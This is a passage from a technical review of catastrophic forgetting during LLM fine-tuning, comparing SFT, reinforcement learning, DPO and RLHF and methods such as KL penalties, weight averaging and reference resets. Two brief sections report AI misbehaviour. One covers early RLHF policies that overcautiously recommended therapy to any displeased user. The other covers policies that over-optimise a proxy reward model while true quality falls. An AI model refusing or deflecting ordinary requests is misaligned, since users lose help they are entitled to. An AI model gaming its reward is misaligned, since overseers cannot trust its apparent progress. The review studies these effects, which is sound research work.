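Models that stay close to their starting point on the training task usually keep more of their other abilities. It is less clear that a KL penalty preserves those abilities, because some of the best results come from reinforcement learning with no penalty.

### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check success. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. Reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. Stronger models wrote the example answers for SFT on mathematics and chemistry.

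The researchers measured forgetting in the language models with six benchmarks unrelated to the new tasks. HellaSwag and Winogrande test common sense, MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and IFEval tests whether models follow instructions with checkable constraints. The other two were TruthfulQA and HumanEval. To compare methods at equal success on the new task, the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between new-task performance and benchmark scores. As the new skill improved, the benchmark scores hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), most steeply when the new task was mathematics. SFT on the chemistry questions showed the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

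Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that many different policies can solve a task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close in KL to the starting model. They also claim that forgetting can be predicted from the forward KL, KL(start || tuned), averaged over prompts from the new task. A developer could then estimate the damage to old skills without testing each of them. (They call the starting model the "base" model, although in the language experiments it was already instruction-tuned.)

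### The image task and the oracle labels

The strongest evidence for this prediction comes from a small image classifier. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a three-layer network on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone. In fine-tuning, any label with the same parity as the digit counted as correct. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

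Across about 500 runs per method, a quadratic curve in forward KL fit forgetting with an R² of 0.96, and SFT and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve. The R² was 0.93 for reverse KL, 0.80 for total variation, and at most 0.58 for measures of change in the weights or internal activations.

The R² was 0.71 for the language models. The 0.96 often quoted for this result applies only to the image task. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit in the language models to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. That is plausible, but it leaves 29% of the variation unexplained.

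The researchers could test this more directly on the image task because each digit had many correct labels. Suppose the starting network gives an even digit a probability of 0.18 for each of the five even labels and 0.02 for each odd label. One SFT run labelled every even digit "0". Matching those labels means raising the probability of "0" from 0.18 to 1, a reverse KL of 1.71 nats. The "oracle" labels keep the network's proportions among the correct answers, so each even label gets 0.2 and the reverse KL is only 0.11 nats. Dymetman's filtered model is constructed the same way.

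SFT on the oracle labels forgot less than reinforcement learning did. SFT on labels produced by a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. In this task, reinforcement learning's advantage came from the distribution it reached, and SFT could do as well or better with a suitable target. This is stronger evidence of cause than a correlation, but the network was far simpler than a language model.

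### Where KL predicts forgetting poorly

Chen, Razin and colleagues (*Retaining by Doing*, 2026) also found that models forget less with reinforcement learning than with SFT. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on IFEval, MMLU or Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles. They tested each model on the other two tasks, a mathematics benchmark and two safety benchmarks. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on Countdown, the model gained 60.4 points with GRPO and lost nothing elsewhere, while with SFT it gained 25.5 points and lost 36.4 elsewhere. The SFT model's win rate in ordinary conversation fell from 41.6% to zero.

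The link between KL and forgetting was much weaker than in *RL's Razor*. The table shows the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points, and the forward KL on the new task. Self-SFT trains on the starting model's own correct answers, while SFT trains on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

| | Drop: IFEval | Drop: MMLU | Drop: Countdown | KL: IFEval | KL: MMLU | KL: Countdown |
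|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, Self-SFT | 6.9 | 34.6 | 25.3 | 52.4 | 39.3 | 796.7 |
| Llama 1B, SFT | 26.2 | 28.9 | 24.2 | 61.1 | 48.4 | 1,254.7 |
| Llama 1B, GRPO | 1.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 70.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Self-SFT | 3.0 | 14.0 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 3.0 | 896.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B, SFT | 6.2 | 11.9 | 29.5 | 47.8 | 9.2 | 846.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, GRPO | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 34.9 |

Across these 18 runs, the correlation between KL and forgetting is only 0.52, so a straight line accounts for 27% of the variation. That isn't directly comparable with the 0.71, which comes from a quadratic curve. But taking the logarithm of KL, which reduces the influence of the very large Countdown values, raises the correlation only to about 0.62.

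In these experiments, GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, has the lowest KL and the smallest drop in every group. But KL is a poor predictor of which of the two kinds of SFT does more damage, since the run with the larger KL forgot more in only two of six cases. KL values also aren't comparable across tasks. Qwen lost 14.0 points with a KL of 3.0 after Self-SFT on MMLU, but 0.9 points with a KL of 34.9 after GRPO on Countdown.

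Self-SFT is also hard to reconcile with the oracle result. Its training data are the starting model's answers with the wrong ones removed, which makes them the language-model version of the oracle labels, yet Llama 1B lost 34.6 points after training on MMLU this way. Its KL was 39.3, against 4.1 for GRPO, so it ended up far from the starting model even though that model had generated the training data. This is likely because SFT trained repeatedly on at most five answers per prompt, which rewards memorising those answers. A learning rate ten times lower reduced both the forgetting and the gain on the new task.

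### Why on-policy data protects old skills

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty forgets less than SFT, and Chen and colleagues used simulations with bell curves to explain why. The usual labels for the two objectives suggest the opposite, since SFT minimises a forward KL, which is called "mass-covering", while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises a reverse KL, which is called "mode-seeking".

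Their target has an old peak centred at −3, with 75% of the probability, and a new peak at 3.5 with the rest. The old peak stands for existing knowledge and the new one for the task being learned. They trained each policy until the share of the new peak it covered had risen by 0.9, then measured how much coverage of the old peak it had lost.

In the first simulation, the policy is a single bell curve that starts near the old peak. It can't cover the new peak without leaving the old one. Forward KL loses less of the old peak than reverse KL (0.64 versus 0.70), as is usually expected.

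In the second case, the policy already has two peaks, one near the old peak and a smaller one at 0.5. Forward KL now loses 0.12 of the old peak, while reverse KL leaves it largely intact. The forward-KL run trains only on samples from the new peak, so nothing in its data helps preserve the old one. It stretches the smaller peak towards the samples and moves probability from the old peak. The reverse-KL run trains on its own samples. At the start, three-quarters of them come from the old peak, which already roughly matches the target, and the rest shift the smaller peak towards the new task.

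Chen and colleagues argue that a language model is more like the policy with two peaks. But the simulation puts old and new skills in a single distribution, whereas a real model mostly uses its old skills on other prompts, where training affects its answers through shared weights. The protection against forgetting also weakened when the smaller peak started further from the new one, so reinforcement learning will probably cause more forgetting when a task needs answers unlike any the model already gives.

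Experiments on real models support the role of on-policy data more directly. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions. Two were on-policy: GRPO and a version of it that trains only on the model's correct answers. The other two were offline: SFT and SimPO, which also learns from incorrect answers produced by another model. The on-policy methods retained more than the offline ones, whether or not they used incorrect answers. Chen and colleagues found that the data can be slightly out of date. When they generated new answers at the start of each pass over the prompts, SFT on two Qwen models matched or beat ordinary SFT on the new task, with little or no more forgetting than GRPO.

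Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, with a pass-or-fail reward, policy-gradient training converges to the passing policy with the lowest reverse KL from the starting model. The proof requires a family of policies with a geometry that neural networks generally lack, so it explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee the result.

A model can still forget during on-policy training. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, recorded the successful answers from GRPO runs and used SFT to train fresh models on them, either in their original order or shuffled. Llama 3.2 3B then solved 53.2% of programming problems on one attempt with the original order and 57.0% with the shuffled order. With 64 attempts, it solved 71.2% at least once with the original order and 77.6% with the shuffled order. The data were the same, so the order caused the difference. GRPO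 learns only from prompts where some answers pass and others fail, so problems the model has mastered drop out of training and it can drift away from their solutions.

Training on self-generated text doesn't always preserve capability either. In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, on science problems. Its average over five general benchmarks fell from 81.0 to 55.5 with SFT, and to about 57 with a form of self-distillation designed to keep the training text close to the model's own output.

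### Does adding a penalty help?

KL could predict forgetting even if penalising KL did not reduce forgetting, because a high learning rate and many updates increase both. The penalty also applies only to training prompts, so a model could stay close to its reference on those prompts while changing on others that need its other skills.

The usual penalty, reverse KL, also runs in the opposite direction from Shenfeld and colleagues' predictor, forward KL. This difference matters most when a model stops doing something altogether, like the policy in the two-answer example that always answers A. A lost skill can look like that, and reverse KL may barely increase when it happens.

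Chen and colleagues tested the KL penalty by running GRPO with a β of 0.05 and with no penalty. The balance between gains on the trained task and losses on other tasks was similar for every model and task except the Llama models trained on IFEval. This result shows that the penalty isn't the main reason reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. But the experiment is a weak test of whether a penalty can help, because every MMLU and Countdown run with the penalty lost less than one point on other tasks. If runs without it did about as well, there was almost no forgetting for the penalty to prevent.

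SFT can change behaviours outside the target task more than RLVR does. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained four instruction-tuned models on mathematics and programming and tracked 15 behaviours, including refusal, truthfulness, flattery and willingness to accept correction. SFT shifted the scores by an average of 4.96 points, up or down, and RLVR by 1.53. The RLVR runs used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of on-policy data.

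The researchers then added a reverse-KL penalty to SFT for two of the models. Each row covers 112 scores. "Equivalent" means that a statistical test found the change to be within 5 points of zero. Scores counted in neither column were inconclusive.

| β | Mean shift (points) | Shifted | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 | 33 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 | 30 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 | 35 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 | 46 |

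The largest penalty halved the average shift, but a smaller shift doesn't mean better alignment. Without a penalty, SFT produced improvements about as often as losses, and the penalty undid some of both. Each configuration was trained only once, so the small differences between neighbouring rows could be noise.

Chavan and colleagues got less favourable results when they added a reverse-KL penalty to SFT of Qwen3-8B, with coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1. Weak penalties didn't prevent forgetting, and stronger ones hindered learning of the new task without preserving old abilities. The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Elcock and colleagues' penalty reduced the average shift by only 9% or 19% at a β of 0.05 or 0.1, and Chavan and colleagues didn't go as high as 0.5. Elcock and colleagues also mostly tracked alignment behaviour, while Chavan and colleagues mostly tracked general ability.

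In reinforcement learning, Shen and colleagues found that KL penalty coefficients of 0.001 and 0.01 reduced forgetting on programming but limited the gains. On mathematics, the penalty did worse than replaying earlier successful answers. A penalty designed to preserve capability may do better. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a loss with two parts, one of which is a forward KL restricted to correct answers. Removing that part when training Qwen3-1.7B caused pronounced forgetting in mathematics. The design of a penalty can therefore matter as much as its strength, although this result comes from one small model.

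### Does this carry over to preference training?

Most of this evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers. Their rewards don't depend on tone, length or politeness, so a model can learn the task without changing those habits. A preference reward depends on such qualities in nearly every response, which could produce broader changes. Instruction following is the closest of Chen and colleagues' three tasks to preference training. It is also the only one where GRPO lost more than a point elsewhere, and the only one where removing the penalty made a difference for any model.

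DPO may also lack the protection against forgetting that on-policy data provides. SimPO, the only offline preference method tested in *RL's Razor*, caused roughly as much forgetting as SFT. But that test used answers from other models, and pairs sampled from the model being trained might cause less forgetting.

Direct measurements of capability loss from preference training vary widely. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), a model's average on six general benchmarks fell by 0.071 over the whole procedure, with continued pretraining accounting for 0.063 of that and the preference stage for 0.008. Half of the training data was general preference data meant to limit forgetting. *CapTrack* (2026) compares instruction tuning with DPO for adapting models to new domains and finds that instruction tuning is often the main cause of forgetting.

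InstructGPT's developers had to repair drops in its scores on public benchmarks, and *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DPO and two related methods lowered scores on common-sense questions. Some responses gave the text of an option when the test required a choice between options, and others said "Sorry, I don't know." A model can fail in these ways because it has lost the answer format, even though it still has the knowledge.

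Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, shows that losses within one model can vary widely by task. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B eight times with a length-normalised form of DPO, a β of 0.5 and an added SFT term, then tested three tasks involving financial filings. Scores fell by 0.55 points for extracting details from a passage, 3.52 for writing structured tool calls and 30 for sorting requests into five categories. An average over the three tasks would hide these differences. Most of the preferred responses in training were analyses of about 200 words, while the sorting task requires a bare label. This mismatch in style is a plausible cause of the uneven losses, but three tasks are too few to establish it.

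The scoring method can also make a model appear to lose capability it still has. Partway through Yuan's training, extraction accuracy was 61.6% under exact matching, but 98.8% when "Item 1" and "1" were counted as the same answer.

*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) studies the reverse problem, whether a model keeps its alignment when someone fine-tunes it for another task. Safety and helpfulness rewards fell as KL from the earlier model grew, and they fell less in larger models. The loss of preference-trained behaviour is therefore also correlated with KL, but this again doesn't show that KL causes the loss.

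Few experiments vary β in preference training and also measure general ability. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tried three values of β and scored the models on MMLU, GSM8K and AlpacaEval. After three rounds of training, the middle value, 0.03, did best on all three benchmarks. But the strength of an exploration bonus changed along with β, so the KL penalty may not explain the result.

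In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) ran a much finer sweep of β, training three 7-billion-parameter models with DPO at 13 values from 0.0005 to 0.1. The tests measured how strongly each model favoured a right answer over a wrong one. In Mistral-7B, arithmetic scores barely changed. Logic scores rose above zero only in a narrow band around 0.01, where different random seeds could give opposite results. Format-following scores were far higher at the smallest β than at any other. Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 responded differently to changes in β.

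In DPO's objective, a larger β holds the model closer to the reference model, but Pollanen treats it as stronger pressure from the preferences. The paper's figures seem to fit the usual reading. For Mistral, the reported margin between preferred and rejected responses was 1.4 at the smallest β and 8.3 at the largest. If those margins include the factor of β, as is standard, the underlying gaps in log-ratio were about 2,800 and 83 nats, so the model drifted much further at the smallest β. In that case, the model with the best format score had also drifted furthest. But each skill had only two to four test items, and most values of β had a single run, so the sweep can't show whether a larger β preserves ability.

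## What preserves a model besides a penalty?

Because a KL penalty is measured only on the training prompts, developers also use other methods to protect the model's existing abilities. They can keep training on pretraining text, average the tuned weights with earlier ones, update the reference model during training, or restrict how the weights can change. Some of these methods keep the model closer to where it started, while others allow more drift but are meant to make it less harmful.

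### Mixing in pretraining text

The best-known example is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that RLHF lowered its scores on several public benchmarks, a loss they called an alignment tax. To repair it, they added a third term to the usual objective:

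J = E[r(y)] − β KL(π || SFT) + γ E[ln π(z)]

Here z is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data. The new term is the ordinary pretraining objective, so it directly raises the probability of that text. InstructGPT was trained with β set to 0.02 and γ to 27.8, using eight pretraining passages for every RLHF response.

The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few worked examples. SQuADv2, DROP and QuAC test reading comprehension.

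| | GPT-3 | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC | 45.4 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The pretraining text recovered all of the lost performance on three benchmarks and about three-quarters of it on DROP and translation. The researchers had used SQuADv2 and DROP to choose γ, so the other three benchmarks provide more independent evidence. The pretraining text recovered less when the prompt had no worked examples. On DROP in that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the RLHF model 13.1 and the RLHF model trained with pretraining text 15.2. A separately trained SFT model scored only 15.8, which suggests that most of the decline came from SFT.

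Labellers liked the models about equally with and without the pretraining text, but adding the text reduced the gain in truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, RLHF alone raised the 1.3-billion-parameter model's share of true answers from 31% to 55%, while RLHF with pretraining text left it at 30%. The largest model's share rose from 28% to 76% with RLHF alone and to 71% with pretraining text. A likely reason is that the pretraining corpus contains the misconceptions that TruthfulQA asks about.

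Increasing the KL penalty worked less well than mixing in pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.3B model without pretraining text and raised the KL coefficient β as high as 2.0, a hundred times its normal value, with GPT-3 itself as the reference model. Scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, and reward on held-out prompts fell sharply. Mixing in pretraining text with a loss coefficient γ of 20 or more restored both scores and reduced reward much less.

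The policy started from a fine-tuned model, and the penalty covered only its responses to customers' prompts. Training with the penalty therefore did not directly restore its behaviour on reading-comprehension passages, even though the optimal policy is almost identical to GPT-3 when β is large enough. The pretraining text covers a much wider range of inputs.

The main drawback of including pretraining text is the extra computation. It doubled training time, although the full 175B run still used less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. When the amount of text was halved, the model's loss on pretraining data often rose during training. Developers also need the original corpus, which many open-weight models don't come with. Lambert lists pretraining gradients among the additions that developers mostly dropped in later generations of models, so the method no longer seems to be a standard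 part of RLHF.

### Averaging the weights before and after RLHF

Model averaging needs neither the corpus nor any further training. If θ₀ holds the weights before RLHF and θ the weights after it, the averaged model has weights

θ(α) = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ

If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.70, an α of 0.2 sets it to 0.54. A developer can try many values of α on one finished model, but each new β needs another training run.

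Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tested averaging OpenLLaMA-3B's weights from before and after preference fine-tuning. To fine-tune the model, they repeatedly sampled 32 responses per prompt and trained it on the one that a reward model scored highest. As reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while common-sense scores rose before falling. Averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and benchmark scores than nearly all the alternatives they tried, including early stopping, low-rank updates and penalties on changes to the weights.

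They also compared averaging with adding pretraining text, using up to four times as much of it as alignment data. Adding text gave better results than averaging on reading comprehension but worse results on common sense and translation. Even the largest sample was well under 1% of the 1.2-trillion-token pretraining corpus, so it may have contained few examples relevant to some abilities.

One PPO experiment compared averaging with KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A larger penalty reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging kept much more benchmark performance for the same loss of reward. Comparing the methods along the whole trade-off is fairer than comparing one setting of each, but the test was small, with three penalty values on a 3B model, and it used a learned reward to measure alignment.

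Averaging partly works like a stronger KL penalty applied after training. Between two nearby models, token scores change roughly in proportion to the weights. For a single choice, the averaged policy is then proportional to ref^(1−α) × π^α. If π is the KL-penalised optimum, ref × exp(r/β), this becomes

ref × exp(αr/β)

which is the optimum for a coefficient of β/α. In the earlier three-response example, averaging the reference model with the β = 0.25 optimum at an α of 0.25 would give the β = 1 optimum.

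On the training prompts, weight averaging can at best match an ideal KL penalty, because no policy gets more reward at the same KL than the penalised optimum. Real training often falls short of that optimum, so averaging may do better than a penalty in practice. Its larger advantage is probably on other prompts, because moving all the weights back towards their old values affects the model's behaviour on every input, including those where training never computes the penalty.

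### Why an average can beat both models

An averaged model can sometimes outperform both of the models it combines. Suppose two models each answer a question by majority vote of three independent clues, each right 80% of the time. Each model is then right 90% of the time. If the models share no clues, a model that uses all six and breaks ties at random is right 94% of the time. If both models use the same three clues, combining the models gains nothing.

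Lin and colleagues derive a similar result for a simplified classifier. Each model uses n features, s of which they share, and each feature fails with probability p. The benefit of averaging when the two tasks are similar, compared with when they are unrelated, is

F(x √[2n/(n + s)]) − F(x), where x = (1 − p)√n

and F is a cumulative distribution function, so it never decreases. With no shared features, averaging multiplies x by 1.41. With identical features, it multiplies x by 1 and the extra benefit disappears.

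They argue that averaging should help most in a network's early layers, which represent features useful for almost any task, such as word meanings. When they averaged only the first 8 of OpenLLaMA's 26 layers and kept the rest from the RLHF model, both reward and benchmark scores improved. This result matches the theory's prediction, although the proof is for a classifier far simpler than a language model.

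Heterogeneous model averaging refines this method by dividing the layers into three groups, each with its own value of α. It keeps the mean of the three values fixed and chooses the values that make the RLHF model's own high-reward responses most likely. On Zephyr-7B-β, a public chat model trained with DPO, it raised the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate from 8.1% to 9.3% and the reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9. On a Gemma-based version of Zephyr, the win rate barely changed (11.3% to 11.5%), and the reading comprehension score rose from 41.2 to 42.5.

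The paper recommends an α of 0.2 and reports no loss of alignment at that value. By its formula, this keeps only a fifth of the change from RLHF, which is hard to reconcile with keeping all of the alignment gain. Trying other values takes little compute, so measuring the trade-off on each model makes more sense than copying 0.2.

### Averaging during training

Developers can also average weights during training. InstructGPT's RLHF runs kept an exponential moving average of the weights, which moved a small step towards the current weights at each update. Elastic Reset, which Noukhovitch and colleagues introduced in 2023, periodically replaces the policy with such an average and resets the average to the starting model. Because the average lags behind the policy, each replacement undoes some of the recent drift. Further training can then recover the lost reward.

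Elastic Reset, from Noukhovitch and colleagues, needs one more copy of the weights but no pretraining data. Lin and colleagues report that plain averaging gave a better trade-off than Elastic Reset, but they call the latter "stochastic moving averaging", so it is unclear whether their version included the resets.

*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) combines three kinds of averaging. First, it trains several policies separately with RLHF, penalising each one's KL from a moving average of its own weights instead of from the SFT model. The average moves 1% of the way to the current policy at each step, so the SFT weights make up 37% of it after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. The penalty therefore keeps each policy close to the SFT model at first and gradually lets it move away.

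Next, they merge the policies. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the changes that two runs made to the initial weights, and let Ω be the angle between them. An equal merge has the weights

θ_init + [sin(Ω/2)/sin Ω] (δ₁ + δ₂)

If two changes have the same length and are at right angles, their ordinary average is 71% as long as either one. Spherical interpolation keeps the full length, so merging doesn't shrink the update.

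The last step averages the merged model with the initial one, as Lin and colleagues do, and the result becomes the starting point for another round. In tests on Gemma 7B, Ramé and colleagues obtained higher reward at a given KL than with ordinary reinforcement learning. The method needs several training runs per round, so two policies over three rounds would take six. The final model takes no more compute to run than any other of the same size. Higher reward at the same KL is not direct evidence that a model kept its abilities, because KL predicts forgetting only loosely (see the previous section).

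### Moving the reference

WARP's moving average is one way to let the reference follow the policy. A simpler way is to copy the current policy into the reference at intervals. Each stage then has its own limit on drift, but total drift can keep growing.

With a KL penalty, the first stage has the optimum ref × exp(r/β), up to a constant. If that policy becomes the new reference, the second stage has the optimum ref × exp(2r/β), and after k stages it is ref × exp(kr/β). Training for k stages is therefore equivalent to dividing β by k, provided that each stage reaches its optimum. These are the figures for the three-response example with a β of 1:

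| Stage | Mean reward | KL from current reference (nats) | KL from original reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.16 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.91 | 0.07 | 2.54 |

No stage moves the policy more than 0.28 nats from that stage's reference, but the final policy is 2.54 nats from the original, exactly where a β of 0.25 would have put it. With enough resets, the policy gives only the highest-reward response.

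Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, apply this idea to DPO and call it TR-DPO, for "trust region". A hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. A soft update mixes them:

new reference = α × policy + (1 − α) × old reference

DPO's updates weaken as the gap between preferred and rejected responses grows. Copying the policy into the reference resets the gap to zero and restores the updates to full strength. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the benefit by saying that a growing KL penalty eventually dominates DPO's loss, which isn't quite right because the loss has no separate KL term. For IPO, each reset allows another full target gap on top of the gap already reached, so the target no longer caps the total gap.

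Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that the weak updates can keep DPO in a phase where the preferred and rejected responses both lose probability, and that resetting the reference model helps end this phase. In a toy problem with 100 random seeds, DPO moved probability to sequences outside the data, and both kinds of reference update reduced this shift. With Llama 3 8B, updating the reference improved win rates on general chat benchmarks by 9.5 points for DPO and 15.1 for IPO.

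In Pythia 2.8B, at the same drift from the SFT model, measured by KL, the moving-reference methods got better ratings from GPT-4 for qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. The ratings covered 150 provocative prompts, so they show that more drift need not mean worse answers, but give little evidence of whether the model kept its other skills. These methods take modestly more computation than ordinary DPO, which can compute the reference model's probabilities once in advance, because a moving reference has to be run again after every change.

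### Low-rank updates and early stopping

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

A rank-16 update to a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. This saves memory and restricts the directions in which the weights can change, but not the size of the change. Even a rank-one update can alter the output distribution a great deal if its entries are large.

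In Lin and colleagues' experiments, LoRA reduced both forgetting and reward, and averaging gave a better trade-off between the two. They needed a rank of 512 for reasonable alignment when they adapted only the feed-forward layers, but a rank of 16 was enough when they adapted the attention layers too. They note that LoRA may reach a higher reward than full training with PPO, because full training sometimes collapsed before reaching its best reward.

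Early stopping takes no extra compute, but it limits every kind of change to the model, including the wanted kind. *Ambient LLMs* (Daras, Papachristou and colleagues, 2026) shows this for SFT on 215,000 instruction examples. Between two and six passes over the data, the instruction-following score on IFEval rose from 71.0 to 80.8, while MATH fell from 37.3 to 30.0 and TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 63.7 to 59.2. Stopping after two passes would have avoided those losses but given up almost ten points of instruction following.

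### Matching a smoothed version of the pretrained model

Daras and colleagues propose Ambient SFT as a way around this trade-off. It adds a forward KL term to the SFT loss, but raises the temperature of both models before comparing them:

loss = −ln π(y) + λ KL(pretrained at temperature T || π at temperature T)

A high temperature flattens both distributions, which shrinks the differences between them, though not all equally. Suppose the pretrained model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. One tuned model swaps the first two probabilities, and another keeps the order but makes the second and third tokens a tenth as likely.

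| | KL at T = 1 | KL at T = 2.5 | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps the top two tokens | 1.87 | 0.35 | 19% |
| Makes the alternatives rarer | 0.14 | 0.09 | 65% |

At the higher temperature, the term penalizes changing the most likely token much less relative to dropping the alternatives, so the model can learn new answers while keeping more of the pretrained model's less likely options. The temperature changes how heavily the term penalizes each departure but not its optimum, because two models that match exactly at one temperature match at all of them.

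A quarter of the updates use the matching term, and the rest use ordinary SFT. Each matching update needs an extra pass through the frozen model, so training takes about 1.1 times as much compute. The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B after training on about 20,000 instruction examples. The weight penalty penalizes squared distance from the starting weights.

| | MATH | GSM8K | TriviaQA | IFEval |
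|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 33.8 | 53.5 | 45.6 | 37.9 |
| SFT | 24.3 | 61.0 | 36.3 | 58.8 |
| Weight penalty | 35.0 | 72.3 | 45.6 | 41.8 |
| Matching at T = 1 | 35.1 | 71.5 | 43.8 | 49.2 |
| Matching at T = 2.5 | 40.4 | 72.3 | 43.8 | 52.3 |
| Separate T for each data source | 40.9 | 73.2 | 42.8 | 58.2 |

The weight penalty preserved old skills largely by preventing the model from learning to follow instructions. Matching the pretrained model's output distribution at temperature T = 1 is an ordinary forward KL penalty, and it accounts for most of the improvement over SFT. Raising the temperature to 2.5 improved instruction following by another three points without lowering any other score in the table.

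The last row comes closest to a comparison at equal gain, since its IFEval score almost matches plain SFT's. With separate temperatures, the 4B and 8B models slightly exceeded plain SFT on IFEval and still did better on mathematics and factual knowledge. Daras and colleagues did not tune the T = 1 penalty source by source in the same way, so tuning may explain part of the advantage over that penalty.

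These experiments cover SFT, not preference training, and the researchers leave reinforcement learning to future work. The temperature seems to matter most when a model has to change a lot. Plain SFT on 22,000 reasoning examples raised OLMo-3-7B's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 10.6 to 39.8. On the same examples, the model scored 36.2 with matching at T = 1, 44.5 with matching at T = 2.5, and 9.9 with the weight penalty.

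## Does limiting drift hold back alignment gains?

A limit on drift holds back alignment only if further drift would have improved the model. When the reward is learned from preferences, drift usually helps at first and then does harm, so how much a limit reduces alignment gains depends on when drift starts to do harm.

### Reward grows with the square root of KL

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained chat models with up to 52 billion parameters. During training, the reward model's score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy.

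Bai and colleagues explain that a small change in a policy changes the average reward in proportion to its size but the KL in proportion to its square, so the reward gain is proportional to the square root of the KL. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B with probabilities (0.8, 0.2), and B earns one more point than A. Moving to (0.79, 0.21) adds 0.01 to the average reward and raises the KL from zero to 0.00031 nats. Moving to (0.78, 0.22) instead adds 0.02 and raises the KL to 0.00122 nats, about four times as much. Because the square-root relation held for most of training, they infer that RLHF mostly makes small changes. They speculate that in this range the model is concentrating on behaviour it already had, not learning new skills.

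A rising reward model score doesn't guarantee better responses. To test this, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They trained policies against one reward model and scored them with the other. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the second model's scores fell below the first's. Larger reward models were more robust. The test probably understates the problem, because both models can make the same mistakes.

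"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" used a KL coefficient of only 0.001. The KL divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty lowered the average reward by less than 0.1 points. A 0.1-point gap between two responses corresponds to a 52.5% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring one. The researchers wrote that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

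The right amount of drift can also vary between prompts. Some of Bai and colleagues' early policies gave the same exaggerated answer to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. They concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness in the same model. A single limit on total drift would have been too loose for harmlessness and too tight for helpfulness. They partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

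### Where the true reward turns down

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the turning point in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

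Gold reward first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL, these formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α mainly reflects how quickly reward rises at first, and β (which is separate from the KL coefficient) how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, but the best-of-n formula, which they chose using values of n up to 1,000, then predicted the results up to 60,000.

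Setting the slope of each curve to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Relative to its peak, each curve has the same shape whatever the coefficients:

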